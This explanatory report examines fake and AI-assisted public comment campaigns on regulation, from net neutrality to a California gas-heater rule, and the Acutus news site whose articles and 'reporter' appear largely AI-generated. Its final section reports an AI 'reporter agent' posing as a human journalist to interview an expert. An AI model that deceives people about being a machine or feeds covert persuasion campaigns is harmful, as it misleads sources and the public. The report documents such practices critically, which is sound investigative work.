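# AI-Generated Persuasion in the Public Debate over AI Regulation

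## What counts as astroturfing in the debate over AI rules?

Astroturfing is organised or paid advocacy presented as the spontaneous view of independent citizens. The practice is decades older than artificial intelligence, but it used to cost more. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a plausible letter from a worried parent in seconds, then another with almost no phrases in common. Governments are asking for public comments as they decide how to regulate the companies that build these models. Those comments may come from citizens writing unaided, from citizens using a chatbot, or from someone who has paid people to comment or made up the commenters.

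In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, published a proposed policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. The FTC (2026) invited public comments until July 31 and promised to post them on Regulations.gov, the website most federal agencies use for public comments. In its comment, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the commission a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and urged the commission to withdraw it. Officials know who EFF is, but they don't know who is behind a three-paragraph comment from a stranger, for or against, because the site tries to keep out automated submissions but doesn't ask for proof of identity.

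The site's comment counts were also unreliable that summer. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, report that anyone who attached a file to a comment could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site would add that number to the public total. They tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket (the public file that holds a proposal and the comments on it), and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question on September 4, five weeks after the FTC's deadline. The loophole is not evidence that anyone inflated the FTC's count.

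### Who has to answer

In the United States, the firmest duty to respond to the public comes with notice-and-comment, the procedure for making most federal regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule and takes comments from anyone before making the rule final. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, summarised the law in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). The Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to consider the "relevant matter presented" and to explain the rule's basis and purpose. If someone challenges the rule in court, the agency must show that it considered and answered every comment that raised a significant issue. Judges long treated this requirement as part of the test for whether a rule was arbitrary. The legal scholar Levin notes that the Supreme Court first called it a procedural duty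 in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015).

An agency's legal duty to address a comment depends on whether the comment is "significant". Marcum and Paine (2026), two former officials who had to read and answer such comments, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many they receive. The political scientist Steven Balla told Nextgov/FCW for *Spamming democracy* that the law does not require agencies to react to who sent a comment, either. So ten thousand copies of a slogan create no more legal obligation than one, while a single technical comment full of invented data may oblige staff to look into it.

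Most federal consultations on AI are requests for information (RFIs), in which an agency asks for views before proposing any rule and has no duty to respond to them. The White House's science office, for example, asked which existing federal laws and regulations "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The privacy group EPIC rejected the premise in its *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, and the office was free to ignore that reply. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, which covered both proposed rules and RFIs at ten agencies. They kept only dockets that led to some government response, such as guidance or a white paper, so their collection cannot be used to measure how often agencies asked for views and then did nothing. The FTC's proposal was a general statement of policy rather than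 a rule or an RFI. The Act exempts such statements from notice-and-comment, but the commission invited comments anyway.

The European Union's founding treaty requires the European Commission to consult widely. Under its own guidelines, the Commission should also publish a summary of the responses, but respondents have no right to an individual reply. British ministers have no general duty to consult, but if they choose to, the courts expect them to do it while the plan can still change and to consider the responses conscientiously.

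A letter to a legislator creates no legal duty in the United States. Politicians answer because the writer might vote for them, which is also why people invent fake constituents. Officials don't have to read letters to the editor or social media threads either. But activity in one channel affects the others. In 2026, reporters cited 500,000 comments on a White House budget office proposal about federal grants as a measure of public interest, but Marcum and Haddad put the true number at a little over 164,000.

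### What the word covers

The word "astroturfing" goes back to Lloyd Bentsen, a senator from Texas who received many letters in 1985 opposing a plan to raise taxes on alcohol. He reportedly said that "a fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astroturf", a brand of artificial grass. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, retell the story without vouching for it and ask who wrote the letters. It might have been the liquor lobby, people it paid, or citizens who signed and posted letters the industry had drafted. Most readers would judge these cases differently, and so do scholars. In 41 articles on the subject, Alloing and colleagues found both narrow definitions, which contrast astroturfing with genuine grassroots activity, and broad ones, which include fake product reviews and undeclared funding of real citizens' groups.

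Alloing and colleagues propose judging the sponsor and the public separately. Friends of Glass has real supporters but a hidden sponsor. It presents itself as a movement of European citizens who like glass bottles, but a public relations agency runs it for the bottle makers. A disclosed sponsor does not guarantee honest participants either. Anyone could see whose interest was served by a set of tweets against unionisation, supposedly from Amazon employees, but Alloing and colleagues judged the voices inauthentic.

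Corporate funding does not by itself make a campaign astroturfing. Walker's *Grassroots for Hire* describes an industry of consultants who organise public participation for large corporations. Walker, a sociologist, told Good Authority that much of their work is what any citizens' group does, such as looking for supporters, studying the opposition and building alliances, but with better data and more funding. If the supporters exist, agree to what goes out under their names and can see who is asking, the result is a mass comment campaign, which is lawful. It becomes astroturfing when the organiser hides its role and presents the campaign as spontaneous.

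### Four questions to ask of a message

Complaints about AI astroturfing tend to run together four questions that can have quite different answers.

| Message | Did a model write the text? | Does the named person exist, and did they agree? | Is the sponsor disclosed? | Is the content true? | Astroturfing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen polishes a letter with a chatbot | Partly | Yes | There is no sponsor | Depends on the letter | No |
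| A supporter signs a campaign group's form letter | Possibly | Yes | Yes, if the letter names the group | Depends on the letter | No |
| A contractor files a comment under a stolen name | Possibly | The person exists but did not agree | No | Possibly | Yes |
| A company pays for an article without a byline | Possibly | The article names nobody | No | Possibly | Only if it poses as independent citizens' opinion |

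People who use a chatbot to help write their own comments run the greatest risk of being falsely accused of astroturfing. ACUS defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes from software rather than a human, so a letter that makes the writer's own argument falls outside the definition even if a chatbot fixed the grammar. A letter whose argument also comes from the chatbot falls inside it, though a real person still sends the letter and may agree with all of it. In Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, regulation scholars Bridget Dooling and Mark Febrizio observe that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only that the commenter be a person, regardless of who or what drafted the comment. ACUS was less sure in 2021, because the Act refers to "interested persons" and a computer-generated comment might not come from one. The two views can be reconciled, since a program that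 files comments on nobody's behalf has no interested person behind it, while a pensioner who asks ChatGPT for help is plainly an interested person.

Using a stolen name on a comment does harm whether or not an AI model is involved. The person named may suffer for it, the thief may face prosecution, and the agency may give weight to experience that nobody had. A nurse's account of an AI system on a hospital ward, for example, is worth reading largely because a nurse wrote it. A lone prankster's comment under a neighbour's name is falsely attributed, but it is astroturfing only if it is part of an organised or paid campaign.

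The paid article is harder to classify. It fits the definition if it is written in the voice of local residents. If it only leaves out who paid for it, it is undisclosed advertising, which misleads readers about the sponsor without inventing any citizens. Every sentence in the article may be accurate in either case. Alloing and colleagues distinguish astroturfing from disinformation, noting that astroturf can contain verified information and that a politician who spreads disinformation under his or her own name is not astroturfing. A chatbot can also insert an invented statistic into an honest letter.

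Authorship, consent and sponsorship each require different evidence. An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, so it bears only on authorship. To learn whether someone agreed to a comment, an investigator has to ask them. Evidence of sponsorship comes from contracts, invoices and disclosure filings. Anyone who alleges that a company is behind a batch of machine-written comments therefore has to prove at least that a machine wrote them and that the company sponsored them. Prose that sounds like ChatGPT is weak evidence of the first. Balla told Nextgov/FCW that what people really fear is a huge volume of comments that are both computer-generated and filed under false names.

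### Early warnings and an early doubt

The security technologist Bruce Schneier described that combination in 2021, in *‘Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns Are Coming*. New York's attorney general had just reported on the 2017 fight over net neutrality, in which contractors for broadband companies submitted millions of comments under real people's names without their consent. Many of the comments were identical, and others differed only in small substitutions, such as an agency's initials for its full name. Schneier expected future fake comments to each have their own vocabulary and examples, because GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, could already write that way. He warned that they could fake support for an unpopular policy, and that officials might stop believing public comments altogether. That would strengthen lobbyists, who can prove whom they represent.

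Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders widened the warning in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* assumed that the chatbot could write regulatory comments, letters to the editor and large numbers of social media posts. They worried more about a system that did not yet exist, one that also understood political networks. It could work out which committee members were undecided and whom those members listened to, and write to each accordingly. Sanders and Schneier granted that such a system might also help people who cannot afford a lobbyist, but they expected the rich and well connected to gain most, since lobbying would still take money and access.

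Febrizio, then an analyst at George Washington University, took the opposite view that month in a commentary for its Regulatory Studies Center. He asked ChatGPT for a comment of up to 250 words opposing a Labor Department proposal on independent contractors, then for one supporting it. The first was convincing, and both resembled the mass-campaign letters that agencies already handle. Febrizio saw no harm in drafting comments this way, since people may use whatever tools they like and the agency's job is to find and answer the significant issues. Some agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, already grouped near-identical comments and answered them together. Anyone trying to flood an agency with comments also had to get past the controls on Regulations.gov. Its web form uses a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. Its channel for bulk submissions requires a registered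 key and accepts no more than 50 comments a minute or 500 an hour per key, and GSA can revoke the key of anyone who abuses it.

Even with the limit of 500 comments an hour, someone submitting day and night could file 360,000 comments with a single key in a 30-day comment period. Officials could stop such a campaign only if they noticed it, which is easier when the comments match. Febrizio left open whether a chatbot could write comments varied enough to escape the software that groups duplicates. He also conceded that determined people could probably get around the safeguards, and that agencies with their own comment portals, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, might be more exposed.

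Febrizio sounded more worried in the April 2023 Brookings essay with Dooling. Varied comments would strain the grouping tools and slow rulemaking. Worse, fakes that seemed to offer evidence might leave agencies unable to tell valid comments from malicious ones, a situation game theorists call a pooling equilibrium, and staff might then discount them all. Schneier's fear is nearly the same. Dooling and Febrizio thought this outcome was avoidable, because agencies cannot legally dismiss public comments wholesale and the courts can step in if they try.

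Some later evidence on volume favours Febrizio's first view. For *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, ran a detector over two FCC dockets. The detector flagged 45 of 972 passages in one (4.6 percent) and 11 of 919 in the other (1.2 percent). But one docket concerned the telephone network's move to internet technology and the other concerned space, and neither is an obvious target for someone faking a popular movement. The worst flaw that anyone found in the federal site could be exploited without a language model, by typing a large number into a box. ACUS evidently considers existing practice open to revision. It advertised for consultants on the processing of public comments in April 2026, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), and in October it issued a request for information on the same subject.

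### When the subject is AI itself

Unlike in most regulatory fights, some of the companies affected by AI rules make the tools that people use to write about them. A citizen, a trade association or a fraudster may use OpenAI's chatbot to write to a regulator about OpenAI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also log users' requests and the model's responses. Those logs could sometimes be used to identify who ordered a suspicious batch of comments, but outsiders cannot normally inspect them, and the company has an interest in what they show. People and firms in the industry also fund lobbying and super PACs, the US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Tran and colleagues describe a related, older worry that regulators depend on AI companies for technical knowledge and that the companies pay for some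 of the academic research.

These are reasons to look closely at the industry, but they don't prove anything about any particular comment. Groups that want strict rules have as much to gain from looking popular as companies that want loose ones, and they can subscribe to the same chatbots. A foreign government that wants to hold back a rival's AI industry can subscribe too. It can also download an open-weight model, whose files are released for anyone to run, and use it without leaving a log with any American company.

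Early in the debate, an AI-written letter to The New York Times opposed the regulation of AI. It was a response to an essay Sanders and Schneier had published in the paper, and they describe it in *We Don't Need to Reinvent Our Democracy to Save It from AI*. The letter's authorship was no secret, so it was hardly astroturfing, but it began to worry them. They blamed the people who direct such tools, and they did not want officials to discount a message just because AI helped write it, if it conveyed a real person's intent. They also wanted self-interested advocacy to be openly reported, whether or not it used AI.

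## How have public comment periods been faked, before and since language models?

The best-documented cases of fake public comments concern broadband, disposable vapes, gas heaters, air pollution rules and a tax on high incomes rather than AI policy. They are relevant here because anyone who wanted to fake comments in a consultation on AI would face the same web forms and risk of exposure. Reporters and campaigners have blamed AI for several of the recent cases, but nobody has publicly shown that a language model wrote the comments in any of them.

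### Net neutrality, 2017

In 2017 the FCC proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery to customers. The agency received more than 22 million comments, a record. In May 2021 the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that its investigation had found nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

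About 8.5 million of the fake comments supported repeal and came from a campaign that the broadband industry paid for. The campaign cost $4.2 million and ran through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast, according to Common Dreams (2021), a progressive news site. The organisers hired lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers, to attract people to their websites with gift cards and sweepstakes and then invite them to join the campaign. Nearly every firm made up the responses instead. Law & Crime noted that the comments carried the names and personal details of real people who had not agreed to them.

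Each fake comment therefore cost the industry about 50 cents. A firm that already had lists of real people could presumably make up their answers for less money than it would take to ask them.

The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies took a direct part in their vendors' fraud or had direct knowledge of it, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). But the companies hid their own role in what the office called a "secret campaign" that passed off industry-directed comments as "genuine, unpaid public support", according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The campaign would have been astroturfing even if every signer had agreed, but the vendors also forged comments.

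Even more fake comments, about 9.3 million, supported net neutrality. A single college student in California filed some 7.7 million of them, using automated software and invented names. Because the student acted alone, this was false attribution but not astroturfing. Without the fakes from both sides, only about 4 million comments remain, so the original totals are almost useless as a measure of what the public wanted.

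Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reported that three of the vendors, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, had to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits. That is slightly more than the whole campaign had cost, but the settlements came more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal. The attorney general's investigators wrote that many of the comments had given the commission "cover". Its chair, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal, so the fake comments may have helped justify the decision without changing it.

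People who found their own names in the docket could complain, but finding out who had put them there took a law enforcement office with the power to demand the vendors' records.

### Disposable vapes, 2023

The UK government opened a consultation on smoking and youth vaping in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT became available. The Department of Health and Social Care checked the 118,756 responses for bots and classed 90,835 of them, or 76 percent, as fraudulent. Public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore described the case in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. They used published consultation reports and information that the department released under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

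Almost all of the suspected bots targeted one question, which asked about restricting the sale of disposable vapes. They opposed the restrictions and said they had heard about the consultation on social media. Among the remaining respondents, 80 percent supported the restrictions. If all of those respondents answered the question, about 22,000 people were in favor, and counting the bots would have cut support to about 19 percent.

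The suspect responses contained only multiple-choice answers, which a simple program can fill in without a language model, so headlines about "AI bots" go beyond the evidence. Nobody knows who sent the responses. Companies that sell vapes had an obvious interest in the result, as did vapers who could write a script, but no public evidence points to either.

Maani and Gilmore also could not check the department's classification. This is a weakness because a genuine social media campaign can look similar to a bot attack, with a burst of respondents who all give the same answer and say they came from the same place. Still, by the same rough arithmetic, support would have fallen to half only if nearly 17,000 of the excluded responses, almost one in five, had come from real opponents.

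The bot responses did not prevent a ban on the sale of disposable vapes, which took effect in June 2025. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* refers to nearly 28,000 responses, which matches the number left after the exclusions.

Officials may also hear claims of bot activity that nobody can prove. An opinion piece in The Critic, a British magazine, described one such dispute, over a European Commission consultation in which many respondents objected to paying more for vaping liquid. A Politico newsletter raised suspicions about the responses and quoted a critic who suggested that the Commission should disregard the results. Within hours, Clearing The Air, a website about reducing the harm from smoking, published an analysis its journalists had been working on for weeks. They had used language models to examine the responses and found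 little repeated text and no suspicious surges.

The magazine considered the allegation debunked. Those checks would probably expose crude copying, but they would be less likely to catch someone who varied the wording with a language model and spread the submissions over several days. Still, the accusers had to show that the responses were fake, and a large number of responses from annoyed vapers is not evidence that bots were involved.

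### Gas heaters in Southern California, 2025

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules for furnaces and water heaters that staff had spent nearly two years preparing. The rules set rising sales targets for electric models and put a fee on gas ones. The agency estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an agenda item normally draws only a handful of comments.

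The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology also ran the investigation, under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article on the website of the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its "database of advocates". If that figure is right, about 4 percent of them sent a message.

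In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura quotes Klink as saying that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach. Such a guarantee gives a vendor a reason to cut corners if too few people respond, but it is not evidence that CiviClick did so.

If the people named on the emails agreed to send them, this was a mass comment campaign with an unidentified client. Klink described it to the Times as a way to inform residents about the cost of the rules and make it easy for them to write to the board, but did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid. Environmental groups point out that Klink is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which fought the rules. But the firm has more than 100 clients, so Sempra being one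 of them doesn't show that it paid for the emails.

The district's staff also had doubts about the emails. One thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule the agency itself had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address may be innocent, because advocacy platforms often send messages on behalf of supporters. The mistaken thanks suggests carelessness, but either a person or a language model could have made that error.

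Agency staff contacted some of the named senders to ask whether they had written to the agency or let someone else write for them. Published accounts of this check vary. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that staff contacted "roughly 175" people. The Times reports that at least three people in a small sample denied writing, and later adds that only five people replied. Nichols, in *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, wrote that a majority of respondents had denied sending the comments.

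The full figures reconcile these accounts. Rainbow Yeung, a spokesperson for the agency, told Takemura that staff had contacted 172 people and received five replies. Two people confirmed that they had sent letters, and the other three, who were Nichols's majority, had no knowledge of them.

Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, since people should know about any letter sent in their name, but they do not establish how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Even if the five people who replied had been a random sample of all the senders, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the share of false emails would run from about 15 to about 95 percent. They were not a random sample, because 97 percent of the people contacted never answered. Someone who had never heard of the campaign might reply in anger, or might delete an unexpected message from a government cybersecurity team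 as a likely scam. A real sender might have forgotten filling in a form months earlier. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

The claim that AI wrote the emails has even less support. The Times' original headline and opening attributed the comments to an AI-powered platform, but the article acknowledged that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since told the Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI in this campaign, although the company offers clients AI that personalises messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The agency's internal review examined language patterns and metadata, the technical information attached to each email. Planning Magazine reports that the agency found the emails suspect but did not conclude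 that AI had generated them.

The board voted 7-5 against the rules. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported at the time that the board decided to consider alternatives. Agency insiders told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the outcome. But the board also faced other pressure. The US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and by Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the board meeting, online or in person, and many of the opponents among them worried about the cost.

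In February 2026, advocates asked prosecutors to find out who had funded the campaign and whose identities it had used (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*). By mid-March, no one had opened a formal investigation, according to Takemura. Nastri told the board that month that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" way of verifying the comments and a secure portal for future ones.

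### Emails to Bay Area regulators

There is better evidence of false attribution in a smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities and fossil fuel companies, used a public records request to obtain 85 emails sent to Bay Area Air District board members. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of them were sent under people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). One of those people, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

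At least 12 percent of the known emails were therefore false, and the share may be higher because not all of the other 75 names are known to be genuine. No one has nearly as firm a figure for Southern California.

The emails came through Speak4, a platform that advertises its use of AI, on behalf of the Common Sense Coalition, a project of the Bay Area Council. The council is a business group whose members include Chevron, Phillips 66 and the Western States Petroleum Association. The Sierra Club treats this connection as evidence of a fossil fuel campaign, but it also says that the source of the money remains unknown. An oil company's membership in the council does not show that it paid for the emails or knew that some were false. The net neutrality case is a reason for caution, because the broadband companies hired vendors to find supporters and the vendors forged them instead.

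The emails asked for studies of how the district's rules would affect the local economy. The Sierra Club says the law already requires the district to do these studies. A resident might not know that, so the mistake does not prove the request was fake.

The false names were harder to find because the campaign sent its messages straight to board members, not to a public docket where residents could have come across their own names. Without the records request, the 10 people might never have learned of the messages. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and discovered that the constituents who had supposedly sent them had not done so and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick had also run that campaign, according to Takemura, who cites a 2025 report by E&E News.

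As in Southern California, there is little evidence that AI wrote anything. The Common Sense Coalition says its campaign did not use AI. The column by Nichols, a former chair of California's statewide air regulator, accused the group of using it, but the Los Angeles Times later corrected that phrase. A company that advertises AI to attract customers may still send letters written by people. Campaigners against the industry have relied heavily on those advertisements, even though the allegation of forged names is more serious and far better supported.

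In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both air-quality campaigns, according to a Sierra Club press release that CleanTechnica reprinted as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). The release's subheading refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments," but CiviClick's chief executive had already denied using AI to produce them.

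### Names against a tax in Washington State, 2026

Washington's legislature lets people register online as "pro" or "con" before a committee hearing, without having to testify. The form asks for a name, address and contact details, but The Spokesman-Review reported that there did not appear to be any check on their accuracy. In February 2026 the legislature was considering a 9.9 percent tax on personal income above $1 million. Some 61,000 people signed in against it for a Senate hearing, compared with about 19,000 in favour. KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026) reported that by the day before the House hearing later that month, over 100,000 names were listed as "con" and fewer than 10,000 as "pro" or "other".

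Victoria Hunt, a state senator who had co-sponsored the bill, was listed twice as an opponent. Adam Glickman, an official of a union that strongly supported the tax, was also listed as an opponent, in an entry made at 4:32 a.m. GeekWire reported that a former member of Congress and the president of the state teachers' union had apparently been impersonated too. Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigned for the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 false "con" sign-ins.

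Invest in Washington Now also suggested that the problem was much larger, counting over 15,500 duplicate names for the Senate hearing and over 22,000 for the House hearing, with some names appearing 50 or 100 times. A duplicate is much weaker evidence than a denial, because two people can share a name and one person can submit the form twice when the first attempt seems to fail. A hundred entries under one name are harder to explain that way. April Berg, the Democrat who chaired the House finance committee, grouped the two problems together in Washington House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026), which refers to potentially tens of thousands of "fraudulent or duplicate" entries. The House clerk's office opened an investigation, and lawmakers alerted the attorney general.

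Republicans replied that the opposition was real and that the legislature's system blocked bots. The Washington Senate Republican Caucus' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* describes followers posting "I'm not a bot. I signed in CON." on social media. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* found the comment "definitely not a bot" beside names on the official list. The form used a CAPTCHA, but that does not stop a person from typing in someone else's name.

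In Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a blogger tested both accounts against 123,289 House sign-ins, counting each name once on each side and removing names that appeared only overnight. That left about 90,400 names against the tax and 9,100 in favour, still about ten to one, so duplicates and overnight sign-ins could not account for the gap.

That result is useful, but it does not show that 90,000 real people opposed the bill. The method counts a name as legitimate if it appeared at least once between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., so it would also count strangers' names that someone spent the afternoon entering.

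The author also argued that the supporters' side looked more suspicious in proportion to its size. Between 1 and 6 a.m. on February 20, 934 people apparently signed in for the tax. The author's simulations predicted that about 86 percent of those names would also appear during the day, but only 13.6 percent did. This is weak evidence of fakery, because people normally sign in once, and a real supporter who did so overnight had no reason to do it again.

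In another test, the author expected about 60 repeated names among the 934 and found none, which might mean that someone had prepared a list without duplicates. The author concedes that this inference fails if the names came from a pool of 200,000 to 300,000 possible combinations, which seems plausible in a state of around eight million people. The timing is harder to explain, because close to 190 people an hour were supposedly signing in to support the tax while most of the state was asleep and opponents were signing in unusually slowly.

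Both sides had suspicious entries, and neither the victims' complaints nor the spreadsheet showed who made them. The blog's author noted that the public data left out IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and that the legislature might or might not have kept them. A follow-up post, Unmitigated Risk's *Duplicates Are Not the Problem*, argued that the legislature should filter out bad entries instead of dismissing the whole dataset. Filtering works for repeated names, but not for false entries that each use a different real person's name.

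The sign-ins were a poor measure of public opinion even before anyone tampered with them. KUOW noted that they are better at showing how well interest groups can organise their supporters, and that polls had found the tax could be quite popular. The bill became law anyway. In July its opponents submitted more than 500,000 signatures for a ballot measure to repeal it, nearly double the number they needed (The Spokesman-Review, *WA income tax foes file signatures to get repeal measure on ballot*, 2026). The petition shows that opponents of the tax could mobilise a very large number of people, though it does not vindicate the sign-in list.

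Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, wrote that the campaign against the tax appeared to be the first driven by an AI-backed system. The public evidence does not support this. Signing in required no original writing, and the repeated names suggest a much cruder method than a language model. A simple script, or a few people with a list, could have produced them.

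### What language models changed

Faking a wave of public comments takes messages, names to put on them and a way to deliver them. A large campaign usually needs a sponsor too. The six operations had different combinations of these.

| Operation | Names | Sponsor or organiser | What officials received | Evidence of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, for repeal | Real people who had not agreed | Broadband for America | Written comments | None |
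| Net neutrality, against repeal | Mostly invented | One student, for most of the fakes | Written comments | None |
| UK vaping consultation | Unknown | Unknown | Multiple-choice answers | None |
| Southern California | People in CiviClick's database, by its own account; three denied writing | Klink, for an undisclosed client | Emails | Unproven; CiviClick denies it |
| Bay Area | At least 10 people who had not agreed | Common Sense Coalition | Emails | Unproven; the coalition denies it |
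| Washington State | Over 100 reported impersonations | Unknown | Names marked for or against | None |

A language model makes it easier to vary the messages, so nobody has to reuse whole texts or swap a few words, as the vendors did in 2017. In a 2019 experiment with comments on a Medicaid proposal, readers struggled to tell machine-written text from human writing.

But varied wording would not have helped much in most of these cases. The UK and Washington operations needed hardly any prose. In the Bay Area and North Carolina, the false emails were discovered because someone asked the supposed senders, and better writing would not have prevented that.

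A language model can quickly write a convincing comment from an invented nurse in Fresno, but the names are still the hard part of faking comments. Real people can deny having written the comments attributed to them, while invented people may not match any address or voter record and can't be reached if an official calls.

Fake comment campaigns can also still be exposed through their sponsors, because payments leave records and people talk. New York's investigators found that the broadband industry had funded the lead generators' work. Klink revealed the Southern California campaign by boasting about it, presumably because publicizing a success helps a consultant win the next client. But the student who filed 7.7 million comments had no sponsor to expose, and cheaper tools make it easier for one person to act alone.

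Submitting fake comments may become easier too, because AI agents, programs that can carry out computer tasks with little supervision, can fill in web forms. There is no public evidence that an agent did so in any of these cases. Agents would still leave traces, such as submission times and the accounts or internet addresses used, but officials can use these only if they keep the records.

Language models have also made honest campaigns look more suspicious. Planning Magazine describes a British service that uses AI to help residents object to housing projects. A council might receive hundreds of fluent, differently worded objections written through the service, all from real neighbours who agreed with every word. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator who has proposed a law to let agencies ignore comments from AI systems, told the magazine that public participation used to require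 some effort, and that AI could reduce that effort to zero. A carefully written letter used to be modest evidence that someone cared enough to write it. Now that it is weaker evidence, officials depend more on asking the people named, and in Southern California only five of 172 replied.

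## Has the AI industry used AI-generated content to sway the debate?

In the fake comment campaigns over gas heaters and taxes, investigators found false names but no proof that a language model had written anything. In the best-documented case in the AI debate, by contrast, a language model almost certainly drafted most of The Wire by Acutus, a news website that attacked critics of the AI industry, but nobody has shown who paid for it. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives, has conceded that one of its vendors apparently used the site, but says it did not know about this.

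### An email from "Michael Chen"

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen asking for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the full title of the unwritten story, asked loaded questions and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies and campaigns against some of their conduct. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston describes searching for a journalist of that name at the news site Acutus and finding none.

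Acutus went online on December 29, 2025, and published 94 articles in less than four months, on topics including AI policy, Senate races, pharmacy reform and nuclear energy. The site advertised "independent reporting" but named no reporters, editors or owner.

Johnston ran all 94 articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It rated 69 percent as fully AI-generated, 28 percent as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as human-written. Johnston accepts the company's claim of a near-zero false positive rate, but the result does not depend on it. Pangram flagged 91 articles, while a detector that wrongly flagged a tenth of human writing would have flagged only about nine if humans had written all 94.

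The site's own code is even better evidence. Every visitor's browser downloaded a file that included parts of the private editing page, which had a field for background information "for the AI to use when generating questions and writing the story" and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Another public address on the site returned each article's production record. Some records kept an earlier version of a sentence under the label "aiOriginalText", next to a suggested correction.

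According to the records, an automated reviewer checked each draft for problems with quotations, sources, facts and house style, and proposed corrections. Someone, presumably a person, then accepted or dismissed them. The median time from the first decision to the last was 44 seconds, and publication typically followed 10 seconds later. Johnston concludes that people put little effort into the articles. That is probably right, although an editor could have read the draft before making the first decision, and the 44 seconds would not include that time. The automated reviewer also marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and Acutus published all 42.

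Many of the quotations had already appeared elsewhere on the web, but at least one expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, gave the site an interview. He wrote on LinkedIn about sharing thoughts with "a number of independent journalists". Michael Chen was probably a program, because the code refers to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". A person using a false name could have sent the same emails, but Fuller would still have been misinformed.

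About 15 percent of the articles, or roughly 14, were about AI. They cast doubt on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and supports stricter rules than many of its rivals want. They also criticised both Democratic and Republican states for regulating AI, and blamed journalists and activists for recent violence against OpenAI.

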